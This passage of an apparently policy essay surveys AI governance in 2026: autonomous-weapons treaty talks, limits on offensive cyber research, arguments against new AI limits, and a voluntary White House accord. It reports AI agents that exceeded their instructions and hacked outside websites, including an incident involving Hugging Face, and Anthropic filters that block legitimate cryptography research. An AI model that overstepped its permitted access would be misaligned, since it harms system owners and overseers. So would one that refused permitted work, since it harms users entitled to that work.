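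The draft's prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, which supports the American and Russian claim that new bans are unnecessary. The ICRC wants its additions partly so that the text "does not merely restate" that law. The detailed duties for commanders and designers would add more than the prohibitions, because they turn general principles into steps a military lawyer could check.

### Limits on use and limits on research

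None of these proposals would ban basic AI research. Under the December draft, designers and developers would have to take its rules into account, and states would be asked to review a weapon's legality as early as the study stage. States would also refrain from making or acquiring weapons that couldn't comply with the law, except the few needed for training and developing countermeasures.

The ICRC's proposal goes further because it would ban both developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. An engineer who built such a weapon's targeting system would be doing prohibited work, but a scientist who published a better way to recognise people in drone footage probably wouldn't be, since rescuers could use the same method to find lost hikers.

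Some governments object even to indirect limits. India told the September meeting that rules shouldn't impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. Türkiye said it understood that the experts' report wouldn't affect research or require anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text also dropped earlier references to design and development. A government could therefore accept that text and leave most of its weapons research unchanged, though it would still be expected to carry out legal reviews.

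### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The CCW has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, which the Dutch government sees as an important advantage over some other weapons treaties. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, the expert group was to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

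The group adopted its report on 4 September. The report defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, whatever their designers intended, so a government couldn't exempt a weapon just by saying that attacking autonomously wasn't its main function. The chair explained that a weapon still meets the definition if people choose only a general category of target. A missile that officers send against an identified tank column might fall outside the definition, but one that searches an area for any tank would be covered.

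Human Rights Watch welcomed this definition and the requirement for human judgement and control, but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version dropped ethical considerations and the references to making weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also narrowed its scope from all international law to humanitarian law. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so the text does little to stop a government using autonomous weapons against its own people in peacetime, for example in policing.

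The words "human control" were also in dispute. In March the United States rejected them and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September, American and Turkish diplomats described the agreed requirement as "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had called for "human" to apply to both "control" and "judgment". Türkiye said the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control.

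Supporters of a treaty now had a text that everyone had accepted, if reluctantly. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations, 70 of them parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Austria said more discussion without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't settle anything.

The review conference opened on 16 November. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, amid a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States proposed discussing non-binding guidelines for five years.

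*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put forward "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the promised protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts of that sentence, and by 3:30 both had been removed. Løvold's account appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for international law, but other reports agree on the outcome.

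The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide later whether the instrument should be binding, according to Jurist. Switzerland, whose ambassador led the conference, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Switzerland has a point, because the experts must now draft an instrument and not just its elements. But Russia and the United States can still veto its content and legal force.

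### The remaining routes to a treaty

The new mandate could still lead to a binding protocol if Russia and the United States changed their minds. Staying within this process keeps the major powers involved, but it risks losing two more years and ending with a voluntary text.

Article 8 of the convention allows negotiations to start without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that one or more states can send a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, currently at least 65 of the 128 parties, a negotiating conference follows, and every country may attend.

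The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough, but the proposal would fail if six of them held back. Some might, since supporting negotiations that everyone accepts is easier than forcing them on Russia and the United States. Among the delegations that spoke early in the September discussion, only Panama suggested exploring Article 8. The article also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so an opponent that attended could claim a veto. If the opponents stayed away, the others could agree more easily, but the protocol wouldn't bind the absent states.

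A treaty outside the convention would avoid that dispute. Supporters could negotiate it through the UN General Assembly or at their own conference, and adopt the text by majority vote. No state has a veto in the Assembly. The United States and Russia have opposed two resolutions on military AI there, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Willing states could also include in the treaty the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

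A treaty made outside the convention would split countries with rules from countries with the most advanced weapons. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September against moving the subject outside the convention, and South Korea and India also feared competing sets of rules. Even members of the treaty might leave when they felt threatened, as some European countries recently left the landmine treaty because of Russia. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, had warned in March of a breakaway treaty.

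Stop Killer Robots says 130 countries support a binding treaty and about a dozen oppose one. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, whose decisions will affect far more weapons than most supporters' decisions will. A treaty without them could still stop its members from buying or supplying prohibited weapons, and could complicate joint operations between the United States and allies that had joined. It wouldn't directly limit the major powers' ability to coerce others.

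### US policy and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Until countries agree on new rules, American autonomous weapons will be subject mainly to existing law, the Defense Department's own policy and any conditions that suppliers can negotiate. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that the people in charge of them be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It also requires realistic testing and legal reviews.

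The appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon, the mission and even the function the weapon is performing. This lets the policy cover everything from missile defence to armed drones, but outsiders will find it difficult to show that a commander used too little judgement. The department can also rewrite its policy without asking Congress or other countries. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, has called for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". The remark doesn't change the directive, but it gives people who distrust voluntary limits a reason to want binding ones.

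The value of a supplier's conditions became a public issue in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the company's AI could be used. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon resisted additional contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". It then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

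No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so a contract that permits any lawful use would allow them as long as they complied with existing law. A contract that specifically banned them would be stricter than the law. One that referred to Pentagon policy could fall in between, depending on the wording. If the contract followed the policy as it changed, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by itself, whereas OpenAI would have a stronger basis for objecting to a later change if the contract fixed the policy as it stood at signing.

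One argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. A company that decides which weapons a country may have is also exercising AI power. And an army can't easily plan around a supplier that might forbid a use in the middle of a war. But developers know a good deal about where their models fail, and a business can ordinarily decline work it considers unsafe. Agreeing on contract terms before a war would also reduce the risk of a sudden refusal.

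One company's refusal has limited effect if another will do the work. If several rivals agreed to refuse together, they could face antitrust problems like those of a joint slowdown. And many autonomous weapons don't need a frontier model. A drone can recognise a tank with a small image-recognition program that runs on its own chip, and a weapons maker can build that program without help from Anthropic or OpenAI.

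## The case for restricting offensive cyber research

A program that finds weaknesses in software has no obvious military purpose, unlike one that picks out tanks for a drone. Engineers have to find a weakness before they can repair it, and attackers have to find it before they can break in, so both do the same research up to that point.

Offensive cyber research is hard to restrict separately because defenders rely on much of the same work. Someone who reports a weakness often includes a working demonstration, which the software's maker runs again after the repair to check that it now fails. Banks and hospitals hire penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to show what needs fixing. A criminal could use the same demonstration and many of the same tools, and nobody can tell by inspecting the software whether its user has permission. Legislators who fear superintelligence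 can at least cap the size of training runs, and diplomats can ban weapons that target people, but offensive cyber research has no comparable dividing line.

Supporters of restrictions argue that AI makes hacking, a rare skill, widely available. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports that AI companies have also disclosed in recent months that their agents exceeded their instructions and hacked into outside websites. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies predicted in an open letter that AI would soon make cyberattacks more frequent and more complicated. They also described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help engineers repair weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

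A restriction could keep that window open for longer. Suppose a new model can find 2,000 serious weaknesses in widely used software, and engineers who have the model can repair 50 a week. If attackers have nothing as good for six months, roughly the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones in cyber capabilities, the engineers can repair 1,300. But if the restriction keeps the model from half of those engineers, the total may fall to 650. Each of the five main proposals has to keep such models from attackers without slowing repairs too much.

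### Banning autonomous attack systems

The narrowest proposal would ban AI agents that carry out attacks by themselves. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. It doesn't endorse any particular red line, but its examples include a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

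Few defenders need to release such an agent without control, so this ban would hinder them little. An electricity company could still hire testers to run one against a sealed copy of its own network. A ban on building the agents would hinder defenders more, because the testers would have no agent to run. The Sanders bill would go further and outlaw any system able to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

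The example is harder to apply in detail because it includes AI that finds and exploits unknown weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on the defenders. The same model could be acceptable if software makers took a week to issue repairs and forbidden if they took six months. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would require developers to demonstrate that their systems won't cross a red line. Governments then wouldn't have to prove the danger, but a developer can't easily show how fast other companies will repair their software.

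The campaign's organisers held six workshops in five countries over six months, and offensive cyber capabilities came up at every one. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a follow-up report from one of the groups behind the campaign, has a chapter on these capabilities. The campaign's published account of its progress describes growing support but no agreement between governments.

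### Filtering general models and vetting defenders

A second proposal is to remove hacking ability from the general models that anyone can use, because a popular chatbot reaches many people who would never learn to break into a computer on their own. However, finding a weakness in code requires understanding what the code does, and so does writing good code. A model that couldn't recognise dangerous mistakes would probably make more of them. Developers therefore mostly train models to refuse certain requests and use filters to block those requests, which leaves the ability in place.

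Anthropic's newest filters, which cover cryptography (the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret), show how this affects defenders. The company now forbids customers to use its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, though they may still look for bugs in cryptographic software. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) quotes the company's admission that the filters may block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and some number theory.

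Anthropic expects the change to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But cryptographers are such a tiny fraction of Claude's users that the filters could block most of their research and still stay below that figure. Grubbs has heard from colleagues that the models now refuse to help with ordinary academic work, including some that the models would have helped with a few weeks earlier. He warns that the filters will hamper engineers who need to understand an attack to choose a replacement for whatever it broke.

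A third proposal is to give the strongest tools only to vetted defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own, only to selected organisations, mainly ones that build or maintain important software. Under an OpenAI scheme, security specialists who verify their identity get fewer refusals. Anthropic runs a similar Cyber Verification Program, though its new cryptography filters apply even to customers in the program.

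Vetting makes good use of a short head start because one fix by the maker of an operating system can protect millions of people. But the checks favour organisations that are already well known. Grubbs expects companies like Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without. Large companies also depend on some software maintained by volunteers, who may have no employer to vouch for them. Checks can also fail, since a vetted employee may sell what the model finds or have it stolen.

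### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export controls, the fourth proposal, are meant to keep attack tools from dangerous buyers abroad. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 41 states that includes the United States and Russia, added "intrusion software" to its list of dual-use goods, which members write into their own export laws. The change targeted surveillance tools popularly known as spyware or "state trojans", according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, and was meant to keep them from repressive governments.

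To count as intrusion software, code had to be designed or modified to avoid detection by tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. The definition excluded several tools that programmers use to examine software, such as debuggers.

The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it. They didn't cover the software itself, which would have made every infected laptop a controlled export. The part on systems fits a spyware company's products well. The part on technology caused most of the trouble, because "technology" in export law includes information, and anyone developing intrusion software needs information about the weakness it will exploit.

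*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, a rule proposed in May 2015 by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have controlled exports of penetration-testing products and "proprietary research" on computer vulnerabilities, among other things. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would have looked favourably on sales to some close allies, but would normally have refused anything that could exploit a "zero-day", a weakness the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They could also have demanded to see source code.

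Suppose a researcher in Texas had found a serious weakness in a German company's software. Emailing the company a working demonstration might have required a licence, and officials might have started from a presumption of refusal because the company didn't yet know about the weakness. Posting everything online would probably have required no licence, since American export rules generally don't apply to published information. The draft could therefore have discouraged researchers from warning a company privately while allowing them to publish the same details where criminals could read them. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States could also have caused problems, because the rules can treat that as an export.

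Researchers and companies objected strongly. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) recounts their concern that the wording covered common defensive products, including antivirus software that updates itself. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* extends this concern to the demonstrations researchers use to prove that a weakness exists. The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump* quotes Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting vulnerabilities, as saying the controls would "interfere with the ability of the Internet to defend itself". Officials published answers to 32 common questions, which led to further objections.

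The Commerce Department abandoned the draft within months. In March 2016 its secretary, Penny Pritzker, promised that the United States would try to have the controls on intrusion software removed from the international list. The other members agreed only to narrow them. Moussouris, who joined the talks as a technical expert, describes the result in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. From December 2017, the list exempted information that people share to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, so the Texan could now email the German company. Virus Bulletin welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), partly because researchers who dismantle botnets need to share the tools that criminals use to control these networks of hijacked computers.

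The United States issued its own controls in October 2021, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), and made them final in May 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. They include an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows many exports without a licence and may cover most countries. But DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warns that the exception depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it helps with only a narrow set of exports. A large security company can pay lawyers to study those facts, but a lone researcher may decide not to share.

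This history supports controls on finished products more than controls on research. A spyware company has a product, a contract and a customer, so an official can ask who the customer is and how that customer treats its critics. An official has much less to examine in a researcher's email. The 2017 exemptions addressed this by depending on why people share information rather than what it contains. An exporter could exploit them by disguising a sale as a vulnerability report, but without them the controls would have obstructed the people who repair software.

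The 2013 wording fits AI badly. A general-purpose model is not specially designed to deliver intrusion software, so the controls probably would not cover it, however well it could hack. Governments could instead control models based on their capabilities, but that would cover many models that companies use to write and repair ordinary software.

### Hacking tools for sale and the Pall Mall Process

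Export controls restrict sellers of hacking tools, but many governments want to buy them. About 100 countries have acquired commercial hacking tools, according to British intelligence figures cited by Panagiotopoulos (2026). France and Britain began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on how states should buy, sell and use spyware, software vulnerabilities and the services of hired hackers. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which came out of those talks, is non-binding.

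By July 2026, 27 countries had signed. Even if all 27 were buyers, more than 70 other buyers would have made no promise. A similar gap exists among companies. The Record reports criticism that participating firms, such as NCC Group and Thales, don't sell the services that cause concern. The organisers have since begun consulting on a separate code for the industry.

The code places little burden on defenders because it doesn't restrict ordinary research, but it also does little to stop a determined seller. It could have more effect if the 27 signatory governments refused to buy from any company that also supplied abusive governments, because some sellers would then have to choose between the two groups of customers.

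### Delaying publication

The fifth proposal is to let the research continue but delay publication of the results. Security researchers often do this already, telling a software maker about a weakness privately and publishing once it has released a fix, or after a deadline if it hasn't. The delay keeps attackers from learning from the results, but in the meantime customers don't know they are exposed and other researchers can't check the finding. The deadline matters because a maker that faced no publicity might never release a fix.

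Weaknesses in cryptography are harder to handle this way because no single company can repair a mathematical method. Everyone who relies on it has to switch to another, which can take years. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), they named no algorithm and said they would withhold their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government before the announcement. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and didn't affect new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

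In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, neither of which affected any system in use. It is sensible to publish attacks when nobody is exposed and withhold them when many people are. Withholding them leaves a business unable to tell whether its own systems are weak, although the advice to move to the new standards is the same either way. Secrecy may not last long, however. According to Grubbs, The New York Times had identified one widely used family of methods as an area of concern by 7 December.

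The US government also seems to have slowed the research itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, according to Reuters (carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The NSA was also considering security clearances for AI staff who do sensitive work, limits on what commercial customers could do, and a first look at significant findings. The agency denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

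One reason for a pause is some intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). A pause would help most if China couldn't make the same discoveries by itself. But two American companies each found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that others can too. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead.

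*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery. Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that people can trust a method only after many researchers have tried and failed to break it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, agrees that limiting researchers could leave Americans more exposed. Their argument is especially strong for the new standards, because a pause would reduce scrutiny of them just as governments and companies rush to adopt them.

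### Who should decide who gets the tools

When an AI company withholds its best hacking model from criminals and abusive governments, it limits their power to steal from people and coerce them. But the company still has the model, and may know about weaknesses in banks, power grids and rival AI companies that their owners haven't discovered. It also chooses who gets help first. If it sells its own security products, it could turn away a competing start-up and cite safety, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

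Some industry leaders would let the government make part of this decision. OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has suggested that governments and national laboratories might keep the most dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for themselves. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make these choices, but it also has more power to coerce people.

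The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both advises Americans on protecting their systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it saw every discovery first, it could use a weakness for spying before anyone repaired it. VandeHei compares the agency's private review of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers the government's handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive.

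Releasing offensive cyber tools to everyone wouldn't spread power evenly. Criminals could use them immediately, while a small hospital might lack the staff to fix the weaknesses they revealed. A restriction is easier to justify if it allows time for repairs that reach everyone than if it lets a company or an agency collect weaknesses and keep them to itself. Published criteria for access, and a right of appeal to somebody outside the company, would make favouritism easier to spot. A deadline for reporting each weakness to the software's maker would matter even more, because a hospital that never qualified for access to the model would still get the repair in its next update.

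## The case against new limits on AI development

People who oppose new limits on AI rarely deny that it can do harm, but they think the limits would do more, for several separate reasons. Speeches and articles often mix these reasons together, although an argument against pausing research may be irrelevant to whether officials should let Nvidia buy Hugging Face.

### What delay costs

If AI helps researchers find a cure two years sooner, it saves people who would have died of the disease in those two years. The harm from delay is hard to see, because patients who die before a drug exists never learn that it might have come earlier. Politicians may therefore restrict AI too much, since they hear mostly from people injured by AI systems, who can hire lawyers and talk to journalists.

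A delay can also reduce economic output long after it ends. In a hypothetical example, AI raises world economic growth from 2% a year to 3%, and a pause postpones that increase by two years. Growth still reaches 3%, but output in every later year is about 1.9% lower than it would have been. With world output at about $120 trillion, that is a loss of about $2.3 trillion a year.

This is an argument against a moratorium, a cap on training compute and any tax high enough to discourage AI use. It is a weak argument against a tax on economic rent, which would leave investment roughly unchanged, or a ban on weapons that target people, which would not delay treatment for patients. Merger control might even speed up progress, if Slater is right that start-ups produce many of the breakthroughs.

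The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that progress will stay safe. If a pause made human extinction even slightly less likely, it could save more lives than would be lost to slower medical progress.

### Existing law and AI as a normal technology

Many of the harms AI can cause are already illegal. A company that sells a carelessly made product may owe damages, and one that lies to its customers may be committing fraud. Competition law forbids monopolists from shutting out rivals. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their best models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any power to license models. The order relies on existing criminal laws to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks, including those by autonomous agents.

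Rules written in advance can also go out of date. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that advances in technology had helped make the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force "obsolete". Duball reports the remark in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and also describes a class action that will test how far existing law can go. A legal group and a law firm are suing OpenAI under California's computer-fraud statute over the Hugging Face incident, arguing that the company can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. The statute covers people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, so the court may have to decide whether a company acts knowingly when its software breaks in without instructions.

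If the plaintiffs win, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its agents, without officials having to approve models. Anthropic has already warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But if a company can't predict its liability, it also can't tell how much care the law requires.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to avoid drastic rules. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off. Laboratories may improve AI methods quickly, but hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to adopt them slowly. Slow adoption would give lawmakers time to notice harms and respond.

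Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than keep AI away from dangerous people. Nobody can keep every capable model from every criminal who wants to write convincing fraudulent emails, but email providers can improve their filters and banks can check unusual transfers. Those measures also stop fraudsters who don't use AI. They think restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They do support some new laws, such as those on incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

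The Hugging Face incident counts against part of their case. Slow adoption gave no protection, because OpenAI's agents did their damage before any cautious hospital or bank had adopted them. Other parts of the incident fit their case. People repaired the damage, and according to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. Courts have long experience with that kind of negligence.

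Liability works worst for the biggest disasters because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion ran a 1% risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion a year, but its shareholders' expected loss would be only $10 billion a year. They would have too little reason to pay for precautions. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount that insurers could pay.

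The argument that governments should rely on existing law counts against licences, research bans and new duties for dominant platforms. The United States and Russia also use it to oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. It does not count against merger control or monopoly lawsuits, which existing law already provides for, and it has little bearing on taxes meant to raise money.

### The rivalry with China

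A limit that binds only American companies could hand their lead to Chinese ones. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his executive order on AI, saying he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*.

Trump made a similar argument at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he wouldn't stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". He promised to watch AI closely through the Justice Department. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called that day for an international framework to manage AI's risks.

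Trump also compared people who fear AI with those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The comparison is weak, because a bad forecast about one danger is little evidence about another. Shortly before the speech, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China joined them, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

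Later that week the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington. The White House said the two countries would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). None of the announced measures limits what either country's companies may build.

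Four days after the announcement, Trump explained why he hadn't wanted to go further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also quotes him saying the United States was "leading by a lot".

Recent estimates put the lead over China in months. One of Reuters's sources put it at 90 days, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind. Neither figure measures the whole gap well. Epoch AI's covers only cyber capabilities, and not all open-weight models are Chinese.

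Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers. If the Americans stopped for a year and the Chinese kept up their present pace, China would end the year six months ahead. But a follower can copy what the leader has shown to work, so Chinese progress might slow once there was nothing new to copy. If it fell to half the present pace, the two countries would end the year level. Chinese developers would also need enough chips, and American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

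Supporters of limits reply that an agreement could bind both the United States and China, so neither would lose ground to the other. China's leaders also have reason to want one, since AI that escaped human control would threaten them as much as anyone. Small steps can come before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, though they had been negotiating about tests for years. A country that is ahead also has more to offer in exchange for a limit than it will once its rival catches up, which is an answer to Trump's reason for holding back.

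Such an agreement would need ways for each country to check on the other, which a channel for reporting incidents doesn't provide. Until they exist, the rivalry is a serious objection to any pause or compute cap that the United States adopts alone, and to a tax on American data centres. It is a weaker objection to a tax on AI services sold to Americans, because Chinese sellers would owe it too. Blocking Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face wouldn't reduce the United States' supply of chips. Splitting up a leading developer might matter more to the rivalry, if the lead depends on the size of a company's training runs.

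### Who can afford to comply

Licences tend to favour companies that are already large. If getting and keeping a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. A pause in training also protects the leading companies, because they can keep selling their best models while nobody is allowed to train a better one.

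Legislators often try to spare small companies by setting a threshold, but training compute is a poor measure of a company's size. About 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost some $50 million in 2025, could reach the Sanders bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in six months. Many start-ups have raised more than $50 million. A higher threshold would spare more of them, but each would still need a license just as it became able to challenge the leading companies.

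Governments could reduce the problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and paying for the safety tests themselves. They couldn't safely exempt small companies altogether, because a model that helps people make biological weapons is just as dangerous when a start-up builds it.

The same objection applies to a flat charge on tokens, and to schemes that give the best security tools only to well-known organisations. It doesn't apply to a higher tax rate on very large profits, or to merger control, which is meant to stop large companies from taking over their challengers. Limits on autonomous weapons protect incumbents only if they require testing that a new weapons maker can't afford.

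### The power to stop research

An agency that can halt AI research can choose whose research to halt. Officials might approve a friendly company's model in a week and keep a critic's waiting for a year. They could ask a company to change what its chatbot tells people about the government, and a company that needed their approval would find it hard to refuse. The agency would also know every developer's plans, which would make it a target for spies.

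The American government already has some of this power, and used it when it took Anthropic's best models off the market. Even voluntary schemes can add to it. Ropes & Gray warns that companies could come to feel they must accept the June order's reviews before release and its special tier of "trusted partners". Officials can therefore intervene in AI development without a new law, and a law could at least give companies published criteria and a right to appeal to a court.

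Limits give officials more power when they leave more for officials to decide. A licensing office judges each model separately, so it has wide discretion. A fixed ceiling on training compute leaves less room for favouritism, although inspectors would need to see what people do with their chips. A tax at a set rate leaves even less. People who fear state coercion should therefore worry most about licences, government stakes in AI companies and remote off-switches for chips. But they have good reason to support limits on autonomous weapons, because those limits restrain governments.

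### The voluntary accord at the White House

On 29 September 2026, a week after his UN speech, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that relies on the companies to check themselves. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it has four parts, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

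- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and tries to ensure that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

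Supporters see the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI as a way to get outside scrutiny without the drawbacks of a licence or a pause. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the accord's text accepts that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

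Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. None of its four parts requires a company to slow down, stop at a particular level of danger or publish its auditor's findings. NPR reports that some of the companies were already taking several of the steps. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

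The companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

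The accord might still have some legal force. American consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving customers, so the Federal Trade Commission could bring a case against a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them. That would depend on whether the commission was willing to act. Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission.

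People who object that licences protect incumbents have reason to be wary of the accord too. Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it himself, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The signatories will meet regularly to update their safety standards. If Congress later makes them law, start-ups will have to follow rules that their largest competitors wrote.

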